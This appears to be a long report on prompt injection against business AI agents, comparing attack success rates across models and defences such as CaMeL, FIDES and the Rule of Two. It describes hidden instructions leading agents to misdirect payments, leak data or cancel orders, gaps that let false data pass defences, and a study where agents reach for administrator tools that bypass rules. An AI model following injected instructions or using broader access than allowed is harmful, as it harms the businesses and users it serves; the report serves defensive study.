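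Anthropic ran the same benchmark on its competitors' models through their public services, which may have included safeguards. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded within fifteen attempts 20.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5.5. Training against GPT-Red therefore barely changed the result on this outside test, even though OpenAI measured one-sixth as many failures on its own hardest set of direct attacks. Anthropic has an interest in the comparison, but the attacks came from Gray Swan.

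The next round of training carried over better. OpenAI reported an attack success rate of 8.5% within fifteen attempts for GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, on a larger Gray Swan set of 1,810 attacks. OpenAI's figure for Sol is seven points higher than Anthropic's, which shows how much the choice of attacks matters. Astra's 8.5% therefore can't be compared with Opus 5's 2.0%, especially because Astra had its safeguards on and Opus 5 did not.

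These benchmarks replay attacks that people wrote against earlier models. Defences that did well against fixed attacks have often failed once attackers adapted to them, so Anthropic also tests its models with attackers that revise their methods. The table below gives its figures for Opus 5 with extended reasoning switched on, along with the two benchmark results.

| Model and task | Attempts allowed | Safeguards | Result | Reported by |
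|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan set of 1,130 attacks (tools, coding, computer use) | 15 | Off | 2.0% chance of success | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan set of 1,810 attacks (tools, coding, computer use) | 15 | On | 8.5% chance of success | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 200 per scenario | Off | 13 of 40 scenarios broken | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 200 per scenario | Probes on | 4 of 40 scenarios broken | Anthropic |
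| Claude Opus 5, operating a computer | 200 per scenario | Off | 1 of 14 scenarios broken | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5, operating a computer | 200 per scenario | Probes on | 1 of 14 scenarios broken | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5, web browsing | 10 per scenario | Off | 11 of 129 scenarios broken | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5, web browsing | 10 per scenario | Auto mode on | 0 of 129 scenarios broken | Anthropic |

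The rows for different tasks can't be compared with each other either, because the attackers, the scenarios and the number of attempts all differ. In the coding test, Anthropic tested Opus 5 against an attacker that had learned its methods on earlier models. An attacker trained on Opus 5 itself might have succeeded in more than 13 scenarios.

The finding that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios attracted the most attention. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasted it with OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that nobody may ever fully solve the problem. But Opus 5 achieved this result with auto mode, inside Anthropic's own software. A company that connects the same model to its own tools without those safeguards is closer to the row above, where attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios. Even with auto mode, a test of 129 scenarios cannot establish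 that the true rate is zero. If 2% of all such scenarios were vulnerable, a test of this size would still find none about 7% of the time.

A model's resistance in one kind of work also does not reliably predict its resistance in another. Claude Mythos 5 came close to Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, with an attack success rate of 2.6% within fifteen attempts, but in the browser test without safeguards, attackers succeeded against it in 71 of the 129 scenarios. Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than both models on the benchmark, at 5.9%, but better than both in the browser test, where attackers succeeded in only 9 scenarios. A company whose agent reads PDF invoices cannot assume that any of these results applies to that agent.

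Both developers have since released newer models. Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November, and OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) eight days later.

### How repeated attempts add up

If every attempt has the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025 and has since surpassed, shows how far this formula can be from what happens. According to Anthropic, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and a hundred attempts 63%. The formula predicts:

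- for ten attempts, 1 − 0.953^10, or about 38%
- for a hundred attempts, 1 − 0.953^100, or about 99%.

The prediction is close for ten attempts but much too high for a hundred, probably because the chance of success varies between scenarios. An attacker succeeds early in scenarios where the model is easy to mislead, and further attempts add little in the rest because the model resists nearly every time.

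Suppose a model has ten possible tasks, and half of all attacks succeed in one of them but none succeed in the other nine. The average success rate for a single attempt is 5%, close to that of Opus 4.5. After a hundred attempts at each task, the attacker has succeeded in only one of the ten, or 10%, rather than the 99% the formula predicts. Whenever the chances of success differ between scenarios and attempts within each scenario are independent, the average success rate over several attempts is lower than the formula predicts.

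Opus 5's results follow this pattern closely. When it operated a computer without safeguards, 0.54% of attack attempts succeeded. With 200 attempts per scenario, the formula predicts that attackers would break about nine of the 14 scenarios, but they broke one. All the successes, about 15 out of 2,800 attempts, were in that scenario, where roughly one attempt in thirteen worked. In the browser test, the successes were in 11 of 129 scenarios, where more than four attempts in ten succeeded.

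So an average of 0.54% can mean that a model is almost immune in most tasks but quite easy to mislead in a few. A company whose process is among those few faces a far higher risk than the published average. It can find out which group its process belongs to only by testing its own agent on its own documents.

Anthropic points out that attackers usually do not know the details of the system they are targeting, and that every extra attempt makes detection more likely. A company can improve its chances of detection by watching for repeated odd invoices, and it can reduce the number of attempts by limiting how many documents the agent will process from an unknown sender. But an attacker can practise on a copy of the system first. When OpenAI tested GPT-Red on an AI-run vending machine in its own office, GPT-Red refined its attacks on a simulated copy before using them on the real machine. An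 attacker who can buy the same agent software as the victim could rehearse in the same way, and the victim's logs would contain only the final attempt.

### Evidence from working systems

Andon Labs built the agent that ran the vending machine, a small but real business process. GPT-Red achieved all three goals OpenAI set. It made the agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI told the operators about these weaknesses, and the operators are testing new safeguards. GPT-Red had a description of the system and could observe the simulated agent's tool calls, so it had more information than most outsiders would. Still, the agent had authority over prices, purchasing and orders, much as the furniture maker's agent has over payments.

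EchoLeak is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. According to Cross, it allowed an attacker to use hidden instructions to extract data without the victim clicking on anything. This matters for any process that reads incoming documents automatically, because the common advice that staff should not open suspicious messages does not help when software opens them. EchoLeak shows that such an attack was possible in a major product, but neither it nor laboratory success rates show how often criminals carry out such attacks.

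PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tries to measure how models do in realistic office work. PromptArmor sells AI security, so it gains when companies worry about these attacks, and it advertises the test as having the highest attack success rates against leading models. It took tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and inserted attacks modelled on ones its researchers had discovered. In one task, an agent analyses a portfolio of bonds and recommends how to trade them.

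With five attempts per case, attacks succeeded in 10.0% of cases against both Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.2, and in 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra. The lowest rate was 2.4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and the highest was 91.4%, for xAI's Grok 4.5. The margins of error for Opus 5, Fable 5.2 and Astra are about four percentage points either way, too wide to rank the three.

Opus 5's rate here is five times its rate on the Gray Swan benchmark, although the attackers had a third as many attempts. PromptArmor has a reason to pick attacks that work, which may explain part of the difference, but a real attacker would pick them too. PromptArmor's tasks are also longer and closer to what companies use agents for, so a buyer should not dismiss the higher figure just because a security company produced it.

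PromptArmor's results also show how much the risk depends on the choice of model. Attacks succeeded in 34.9% of cases across the 21 models in the original test. Most figures from OpenAI and Anthropic describe the newest and strongest models. A company that runs an older or weaker model to save money could face a risk several times greater.

### Falling averages and weak cases

Developers can point to rapid progress. VentureBeat reported that in one test from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, attackers with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These percentages equal 11 and 8 out of 14, so this is probably the same computer-use test in which attackers broke only one of 14 scenarios against Opus 5 in July. In the browser test without safeguards, the share of successful attempts fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.7% for Opus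 5. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully".

OpenAI's models have improved at a similar pace. GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's internal tests, against Gray Swan's attacks, and in PromptArmor's office tasks, where the rate fell from 33.3% to 7.6%. Because these tests use different attacks, the improvement is unlikely to come only from practising for one of them. This is the best evidence that training can teach a model to resist hidden instructions in general, not just attacks it has seen before.

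Critics reply that an attacker who knows a model is weak in one kind of task can target companies that use it for that task, so David C's advice to judge a system by its worst case rather than its average applies here. When the average falls because more scenarios become safe, the remaining weak ones may be as easy to exploit as before. Attackers can also benefit from the same progress as defenders. GPT-Red is secret, but it shows that a developer with enough computing power can build an attacker far more effective than the human participants in a competition, and others may eventually do the same.

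Both sides describe the same results, and whether the average or the weakest scenario matters more depends on what the agent can do. If an agent sorts emails or drafts entries for staff to check, the average is a reasonable guide because each failure does little harm. A fall in that average from 31.5% to 3.7% then means far fewer corrections. If the agent makes payments, a single successful attack in the weakest scenario could cost more than the agent saves in a year. The company would then have to either show that its own process resists attackers who have had time to practise on it, or prevent the agent that reads invoices from making payments.

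Supporters of robust models compare them with an experienced clerk to argue that some failures are acceptable. The benchmarks above do not test this comparison, because they compare models with one another. To find out whether a model is now harder to deceive than accounts staff, researchers would have to give both the same fraudulent invoices, the same access to supplier records and the same pressure of work.

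## Can rules outside the model contain an agent that has been misled?

A company can build an agent so that text hidden in an invoice cannot add a payment, however persuasive the text is and however often an attacker tries. The protection comes from ordinary software around the model, so it holds even if the text misleads the model that reads the invoice. A false amount can still get through wherever the company's rules let the amount come from the invoice. Such agents also finish fewer tasks. On simulated banking work, the strictest versions complete little more than half as many as agents without the rules.

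### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, builds on an arrangement that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. It uses two models: one that plans but never sees untrusted content, and one that reads untrusted content but cannot call tools. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, whose co-authors include one of CaMeL's creators, describe the design in detail. Suppose an employee of the furniture maker asks the agent to pay Hartley Timber's invoice for order 4471, provided that it does not exceed the order total. The process would run as follows:

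1. The planning model receives the employee's request and the tool definitions, and writes a short program for the whole job. It has not seen the invoice and never will.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When the email tool returns the invoice, the interpreter stores the text in a variable that the planning model cannot look into.
3. When the program needs a fact from the invoice, the interpreter gives the text to the reading model, which returns the amount due. The interpreter stores that in another variable.
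4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may receive it. Anything computed from the value inherits the label, so a tax figure worked out from the invoice amount also counts as coming from the invoice.
5. Before each tool call, a policy check looks at the tool, the arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

In simplified form, the planning model's program might look like this:

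```
invoice  = read_invoice("Hartley Timber", order=4471)
amount   = ask_reader("What is the amount due?", invoice)
order    = get_order(4471)
supplier = get_supplier("Hartley Timber")

if amount <= order.total:
    schedule_payment(supplier.account, amount)
```

Suppose the invoice contains a hidden instruction to pay a second account. The instruction may mislead the reading model, but that model can only return a value, which the program will treat as an amount. The planning model could schedule another payment, but it never receives the instruction. The program contains one payment, and nothing in the invoice can add a step to it.

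Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity. The agent can make only the tool calls allowed by a program that is fixed in advance. That program is based only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool definitions. Untrusted content can still influence which of the program's branches the agent takes. For example, an invoice for more than the order total would stop the payment.

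The guarantee therefore restricts the agent only as much as the plan does. If the employee had asked the agent to pay every invoice in the mailbox, the program would contain a loop, and anyone could make it run again by sending another invoice. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports an extreme case from a rerun of CaMeL without its policy checks. One task told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so the file's contents determined which tools ran, and an attack succeeded.

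According to Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, CaMeL also assumes that the user, planning model and tools are trustworthy, so it does not protect against a malicious tool definition.

### Why a false figure can still get through

A fixed plan is not enough for a payments agent, because its plan nearly always contains the action an attacker wants. Garby and colleagues classified 144 combinations of task and attack in a banking test. In 97, the attack needed a tool call that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, so fixing the plan was generally enough to defeat it. In the other 47, the plan already contained every tool call the attack needed.

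If the program took the account number from the invoice, for example, a fraudster could receive the money without changing any of the program's steps. *SPA* uses almost the same example (Girrens and Wang, 2026). Labels defend against this because the policy check can use them to detect that the number came from an email and not from the supplier's record, and refuse the call.

The amount is harder to protect, because the company needs to take it from the invoice. Suppose order 4471 came to £9,000 but Hartley Timber has so far delivered only £6,000 worth of wood. If Hartley invoices for the full £9,000, the amount is within the order total, the account is correct and the payment goes through. The label shows only where the figure came from, so it can't reveal the error. To catch it, the company would have to add another trusted source, such as the warehouse's delivery record, and a rule that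 checks the invoice against that source.

Test results show the same limit. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that attacks using false data instead of commands succeeded in 49.1% of attempts without a defence and 23.1% against CaMeL with its policies on. Garby and colleagues found that several independent designs, including CaMeL, struggle with the same kinds of case, such as when a user asks the agent to read a document and pay whatever it says. If an attacker has replaced the document, the agent can stay safe only by refusing to act on documents.

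The labels can also be wrong. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter treated an untrusted value as trusted once it was inserted into a longer piece of text. They also found ways for confidential data to leak, because the interpreter does not track what a program reveals by *not* taking a branch. CaMeL's creators had not proved that its tracking is sound, and had called for work on such a proof. Garby and colleagues built an alternative and proved its guarantees with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Errors like these can be fixed, unlike the confusion inside a language model, but until they are, the protection is weaker than intended.

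### FIDES, the design patterns and the Rule of Two

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), keeps the ordinary agent loop and relies more heavily on labels. Each piece of data has two labels, one showing whether it is trusted and the other listing who may read it. Data derived from several sources is trusted only if all the sources are, and only people who may read every source may read the result. For example, if Anna, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. Computer scientists have studied this technique, called information-flow control, since the 1970s.

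When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading the text. If the model does read it, the model's whole context counts as untrusted, and the policy check blocks consequential actions such as payments from then on.

A third option is to have an isolated model answer a question about the text in a fixed format. The furniture maker's agent might ask whether an email contains an invoice and accept only yes or no. An attacker can make the answer wrong but can't fit an instruction into it, so a company can decide to let the agent act on the answer.

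With suitable policies, FIDES guarantees that the agent takes no consequential action based on a decision that untrusted text could have influenced, except through short answers the company chooses to accept. It also guarantees that confidential data does not flow directly to anyone who is not allowed to read it. Someone who can see which tools the agent calls may still infer a little about the data. Costa and colleagues left such indirect leaks open because they judged that blocking them would make the agent too restricted to use. Like CaMeL, FIDES cannot protect the content of a field that the policy leaves open. For example, if a user asks for a summary of recent emails, one of those emails may cause the summary to come out empty.

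CaMeL and FIDES are general-purpose designs, and many business processes need something simpler. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns that protect an agent by limiting its flexibility. All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

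| Pattern | What the designer restricts | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Cause the wrong listed action, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Change what goes into a planned call, such as the body of an email |
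| Map-reduce | A separate model without harmful tools handles each document and returns a limited answer | Make the answer about the attacker's own document wrong |
| Dual LLM | One model plans without seeing untrusted text, and another reads without tools | Corrupt the values that the reading model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program in advance, as in CaMeL | Corrupt values that the program uses |
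| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the step that came before the deletion |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate the map-reduce pattern with an agent that collects the month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. If a single model read all the files, instructions in one malicious file could make it send other documents to an outsider. The pattern instead assigns each file to a separate, isolated model that answers only whether the file is an invoice. At most, a malicious file can then be mistaken for an invoice, which its author could also have achieved by submitting a fake one.

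Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is simple enough that a manager could apply it without knowing how the agent works. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside world. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, through a person's approval or some other reliable check.

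The furniture maker's agent has all three properties, because it reads suppliers' emails, can look up bank details and makes payments. Under the rule, it could read invoices and draft payments for a person to release. Alternatively, one agent could read the invoices and another, which never sees them, could make the payments. This second arrangement works only if the agent that reads the invoices passes no untrusted text to the agent that pays.

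The Rule of Two gives much less assurance than CaMeL or FIDES about any particular action, because it specifies which combinations of abilities to avoid but does not track data or check the arguments of tool calls. Meta describes it as a supplement to principles such as least privilege, and warns that a design can satisfy it and still fail, for instance if a user blindly approves a request.

### What the protection costs

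Most tests of these designs use a benchmark that *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced. The paper's lead author, Debenedetti, also led the work on CaMeL. The benchmark has 97 tasks in simulated settings for office work, team messaging, banking and travel. The original version combined these with planted attacks to make 629 security cases, and some later studies use 949. In each case, the agent encounters hostile content while working on an ordinary request. The benchmark checks whether the agent did what the user wanted and whether it did what the attacker wanted.

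Several groups have since rerun CaMeL or built successors to it. *AgentSys* (2026), which proposes a competing design, reports one such test. In the table, arrows point from the less protected agent to the more protected one, and the last column gives tasks completed without an attack.

| Design and test | Comparison | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES, AgentDojo banking, GPT-4o (Costa and colleagues) | No defence → FIDES with policies | 48 → 0 | 98.8% → 52.5% |
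| CaMeL, AgentDojo banking, two models (Garby and colleagues) | Policies off → on | 5 of 622 → 0 of 588 | 67–71% → 37.5% |
| CaMeL, AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini (*AgentSys*) | No defence → CaMeL | Fell to 0% | Fell by more than half, to 30% |
| SPA, AgentDojo (Girrens and Wang) | Information-flow control off → on | Fell to 0% | 53% → 29% |
| CaMeL without policies, AgentDojo split among several agents, five models (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | No defence → CaMeL | 12.9% → 0.2% | 21.6 points lower on a separate benchmark |

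Like the Gray Swan benchmarks, these tests used fixed attacks, which are too easy for some recent models. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack with no defence, while attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 in 36.1% of cases without CaMeL and 0.5% with it. The low attack success rates therefore mainly show that the software works as intended. The design itself is stronger evidence, because the attacker's text never reaches the plan and so cannot change it, however cleverly the text is written.

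The loss of completed tasks is the more informative result, and it is large in every row. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent with GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length. But that basic agent was subject to the same kind of policy checks, which severely limit an agent that cannot hide untrusted text. A company deciding whether to protect an agent needs a comparison with an unprotected one, and FIDES with GPT-4o completed fewer tasks than the unprotected agent in all four settings.

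Better models reduce the loss. Across the two strongest models in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the loss from CaMeL was 13.4 percentage points, compared with the 21.6-point average. Writing a whole program before seeing any data is hard, and newer models are better at it. But the test ran CaMeL without security policies, so the figure doesn't include the loss from tasks that policies would have blocked.

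A filter that looks for suspicious text can reduce an agent's usefulness about as much as FIDES does, without providing a guarantee. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested one such filter, PIGuard, with the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. PIGuard stopped all of the benchmark's fixed attacks but cut completed tasks from 89.5% to 54.4%. When an automated attacker adapted to the filter, 8.2% of its attacks succeeded.

It is less clear how much extra time and computing this takes. Each question to an isolated reading model adds a step, which makes the agent slower and uses more tokens, the fragments of text by which developers charge for their models. Costa and colleagues acknowledge this and say that they did not optimise FIDES for efficiency, but they do not quantify the increase. The nearest measurement comes from Kolluri and colleagues, who tested a successor to FIDES called Prudentia on websites. It needed between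 5.6 and 8.5 steps per task on average, depending on the model and website, compared with between 5.5 and 8.6 for an unprotected agent. Those tasks were simple, such as posting a comment, and did not require the agent to interpret much untrusted text. Using an isolated reading model would probably add more steps to a process that extracts a dozen fields from every invoice.

### When the plan must depend on what the agent reads

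Much of the lost usefulness comes from tasks in which the agent cannot know what to do until it has read something. Costa and colleagues classified only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks this way, but 43.8% of its banking tasks. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file, such as a bill or a letter from a landlord, and do what it says. FIDES is meant to block these tasks, so some of its failures are intended.

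AgentDojo may understate the problem. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested five defences on new tasks that require the agent to adjust more as it works. Most had kept task completion above 50% under attack on AgentDojo. On the new tasks, the undefended model completed about half, and every defence built on GPT-4o fell well below that. A company whose agent handles complaints or negotiates delivery dates should expect results closer to those in *AgentDyn*.

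The first of the designers' three replies is to make more use of limited answers and branches. The furniture maker's agent can have the isolated model classify an email by choosing one of three words, "invoice", "reminder" or "complaint", and then follow a plan written for that case. This suits accounts payable, where most documents fall into a few known types. But if the company writes all the plans itself, the agent becomes close to a fixed program that uses a language model only to read documents. That may be the right choice for paying invoices, but it gives up the flexibility that was the reason for using an agent.

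Another approach is to let someone declare particular untrusted data acceptable, which researchers call endorsement. In the agent that Garby and colleagues built, the planning model can endorse data when it writes its program, before it has seen any untrusted content. With GPT-5.2, this agent completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. Both involved a task to make whatever payment a file specified, where endorsing the file also meant accepting the attacker's replacement. Endorsement allows the agent to complete more tasks, but it accepts the risk that an attacker has changed the endorsed data, which may be the most important risk for a payments agent.

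Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, argue that the usual comparison is unfair. In practice, companies have a person approve each consequential action by an unprotected agent. Tests nevertheless count every task the unprotected agent could finish with unlimited approvals, but only those the protected agent finished with none. They therefore measured how many tasks each agent completes without any help. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that must ask before every consequential action completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks on its own. FIDES completed 50.1%. Prudentia, which tells the model the policies so that it can plan around them, completed 59.1%.

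Rules outside the model give a company more automation because people have to approve fewer actions. FIDES needed 18.8 approvals across the tasks it completed, compared with 48.2 for the ordinary agent. With Prudentia, a person can also endorse an entire email instead of approving each action that follows from it, so a list of ten jobs takes one decision. But if that person endorses a malicious email, all ten actions go ahead.

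The argument is convincing for a company that would otherwise approve every payment by hand, but weaker for one that trusts a well-trained model enough to drop most approvals. Kolluri and colleagues also assume that people make the right approval decisions, and they accept that their rules cannot replace approvals meant to catch a model's ordinary mistakes.

### Who writes the rules

Someone has to write every label and policy. CaMeL's policies are specific to each tool, so a company can set precise requirements, such as where an account number must come from. Girrens and Wang point out that the protection then depends on someone writing every necessary policy correctly. Their own design, SPA, instead applies one uniform rule that less trusted data may not drive an action that requires more trusted data. This takes less work but is less precise. The share of tasks completed with SPA fell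 from 53% to 29%, mostly because the rule rejected plans that used outside information for legitimate purposes.

Labelling fields as trusted or untrusted is harder than published tests suggest. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but a company has no list of the fields that future attackers will use. It would have to decide, for example, whether to trust a supplier's name in the accounts system if the supplier typed it into an online form. Marking too few fields as untrusted can let an attack pass every check, but marking too many prevents the agent from doing its job.

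Some of the preparation takes little work. CaMeL's planning model writes its program before it sees any results, so it needs to know what format each tool's results will have. Peters-Gill and colleagues added this information to the tool definitions and describe doing so as a one-time job for each set of tools. Costa and colleagues covered all of AgentDojo with three generic policies, which suggests that a company might start with a few broad rules and write precise ones only for tools that move money or send data outside the company.

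A program could also derive rules from each request. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes software that turns the user's request into a short-lived certificate, which can narrow the agent's existing permissions but never widen them. If the user asks for a new entry of 23.50, for example, the certificate would not cover an entry of 2,350. No unsafe action went through in 306 trials with real models. But depending on the setup, the system accepted 9% to 27% of unsafe proposals as drafts because the certificates were not precise enough. Tightening the certificates removed this problem but made the agent considerably less useful.

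The wording of the request affects how strict any rule can be. *AutoDojo* found that attacks succeed more often when the user leaves more for the agent to decide. On banking tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, an adaptive attacker succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action open, and 13.9% when the request spelled everything out. If an employee names the supplier, the order and the maximum amount, both the model and the policy check can compare the invoice with those details.

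### Harm from steps that the rules allow

A policy check that evaluates one call at a time can approve every step of a harmful sequence. If the furniture maker lets its agent pay up to £5,000 without approval, a dishonest supplier could send four invoices for £4,900 instead of one for £19,600. *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (Deng, Gui and Zhang, 2026) cites research in which tools that seemed harmless individually became dangerous in combination. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and identified limiting the combined effect of permitted actions as one of the two main unsolved problems.

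FIDES checks only the latest action, but Costa and colleagues say it would be straightforward to keep a history and apply rules to the whole sequence. The furniture maker could then limit what the agent pays any one supplier in a week. This is a partial answer, because the rules cover only the combinations of actions that somebody has thought of. A careful person may be able to list them all for five tools, but the number grows quickly as the company adds more.

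Dividing the work among several agents creates another gap, even if each agent is secure by itself. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, all protected by CaMeL without policies. One read a database of job applicants, another coordinated the work and a third sent messages. The database contained a hidden instruction, which the first two agents correctly treated as data. But the coordinating agent included the database text in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent therefore wrote the attacker's instruction into its plan and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

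The furniture maker would face the same danger if an agent that reads invoices wrote instructions for an agent that pays them. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that whenever one agent can pass on what it has read as part of another's instructions, securing each agent separately does not secure the system. They send instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and the interpreter refuses any instruction that contains text from a tool. The labels stay attached to the data, so the paying agent's policy check can still detect that a figure came from an invoice. In their tests, this design stopped the few attacks that had succeeded against separately protected agents, but reduced the share of tasks completed by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

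## Which tools an agent should have and which actions need approval

A misled agent can misuse only the tools it has, so the simplest protection for a routine process is to give the agent only the tools that process needs. Accounts payable, for example, needs only a few narrow ones. Choosing tools is harder when a job's tasks can't all be listed in advance, because restricting the agent to a few tools blocks legitimate work, while each added tool gives an attacker more to use. Actions that are costly or hard to undo need human approval, which works only as long as the approvers check each one.

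### Four levels of access

A company can narrow an agent's access by limiting which tools the model sees, when it can use them, what inputs it can give them, and how much data they return.

| Level | What the company decides | Example for the furniture maker |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | Which tool definitions the model receives | The agent has no tool that edits suppliers' records |
| Use at this step | Whether the agent may call a visible tool now | The payment tool works only after the invoice has matched an order |
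| Arguments | Which values the agent may pass to the tool | The account number must be the one in the supplier's record, and the amount cannot exceed the unpaid part of the order |
| Returned data | How much the tool sends back | The supplier tool returns one supplier's bank details, not everyone's |

Leaving out a tool is the strongest of these limits because it needs no further rule. But the furniture maker's agent needs the payment tool, so only a limit on that tool's arguments can stop it from paying the wrong account. Limits on returned data reduce what a misled agent can leak. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a calendar agent that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only the meetings of the person asking.

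Surapani and colleagues argue that a company should decide permission at each tool call, because a broad credential issued at the start also covers actions the task does not require. The six agencies illustrate the danger with an invented example in which a company checks a customer-support agent's permissions only at start-up. An intruder takes over a scheduling component, and the agent still relies on the old decision to open account functions that should have needed a new check each time.

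An agent can have far more access than its task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes an assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers keep each project's files in a repository. With one common type of access token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can reach. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs two tools, both read-only. In a reported attack, hidden instructions in a public repository led an agent to publish its user's private code. According to the paper, a token limited to reading that public repository would have prevented this.

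### Agents often choose more powerful tools than they need

Goel's ten runs gave a reason to doubt that a company can leave a powerful tool in place and rely on the agent to use a narrower one whenever that is enough. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents make that choice, using eleven models and 544 simulated scenarios.

Each scenario contained a routine request and six tools, any of which could complete the request alone. Three were narrow, and three had broader powers, such as administrator access or the ability to skip validation. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that the narrow tools were sufficient. Each narrow tool returned a temporary error on the first call, to imitate everyday faults, and worked if retried. The broad tools worked immediately. Yang and colleagues counted a failure if the agent used a broad tool within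 five turns while it still had an untried narrow tool.

Six of the eleven models failed in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small model that companies can run themselves, failed in 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 each failed in less than 10%. In the business scenarios, which include finance, Claude 4.6 Sonnet never failed, GPT-5.2 failed in 9.2% and Qwen3-8B in 61.8%.

Errors led to much of the use of broad tools. GPT-5.2 used a broad tool first in 5 scenarios, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. In another example, a small model had to enrol a student in a course. The normal enrolment tool was briefly unavailable, so the model used an administrator's tool that bypassed the enrolment rules. The student was entitled to the place, so anyone checking only the result would have found nothing wrong. The furniture maker's agent could do the same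 if its supplier lookup timed out and it had a tool that could run any command on the accounts database.

The test is demanding because the narrow tools always fail at first and the broad ones never do. Failure rates would probably be lower if all the tools worked, and newer models may also do better. But temporary errors are common in business software.

Yang and colleagues also tried three ways to change the behaviour:

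- **General safety training** did not reliably help. They used a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. It made two small models much safer on a standard test of harmful behaviour, but their use of unnecessarily broad tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other.
- **Prompting** helped somewhat. The instructions told the agent to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry at the same level before moving up. Their effect weakened after narrow tools had failed, which is when agents were most likely to reach for broad ones.
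- **Further training** on this specific choice helped most. The models first studied 1,994 examples of good behaviour. They then practised in simulation, with the highest reward for finishing the task with narrow tools and a penalty for turning to a broad one too early. The rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with almost no loss on tests of general ability.

After this training, the lowest failure rate was 18.9% of scenarios, for a small model that reasons at length before acting. Most companies that buy an agent cannot retrain its model, but they can remove the broad tools, which prevents the failure completely.

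### A short, fixed list of narrow tools

A company can check a short list of tools thoroughly. For each of the furniture maker's five tools, someone can work out the worst an attacker could do with it, as David C recommends, and set limits to match. The six agencies also advise restricting agents to an approved list of tools.

The drawback is that the agent has to stop whenever a job falls outside the list. For example, if it has no tool for credit notes or for invoices that cover parts of several orders, it must pass those documents to an employee. That is tolerable in accounts payable, where staff already know how to handle exceptions, but in more varied work such interruptions could cancel out most of the benefit of using an agent.

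Companies may add tools or permissions and never remove them. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of cloud services, in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions. They also cite a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, 99.8% of which had more access than they needed. Neither study was about AI agents, but companies often connect agents to systems like these.

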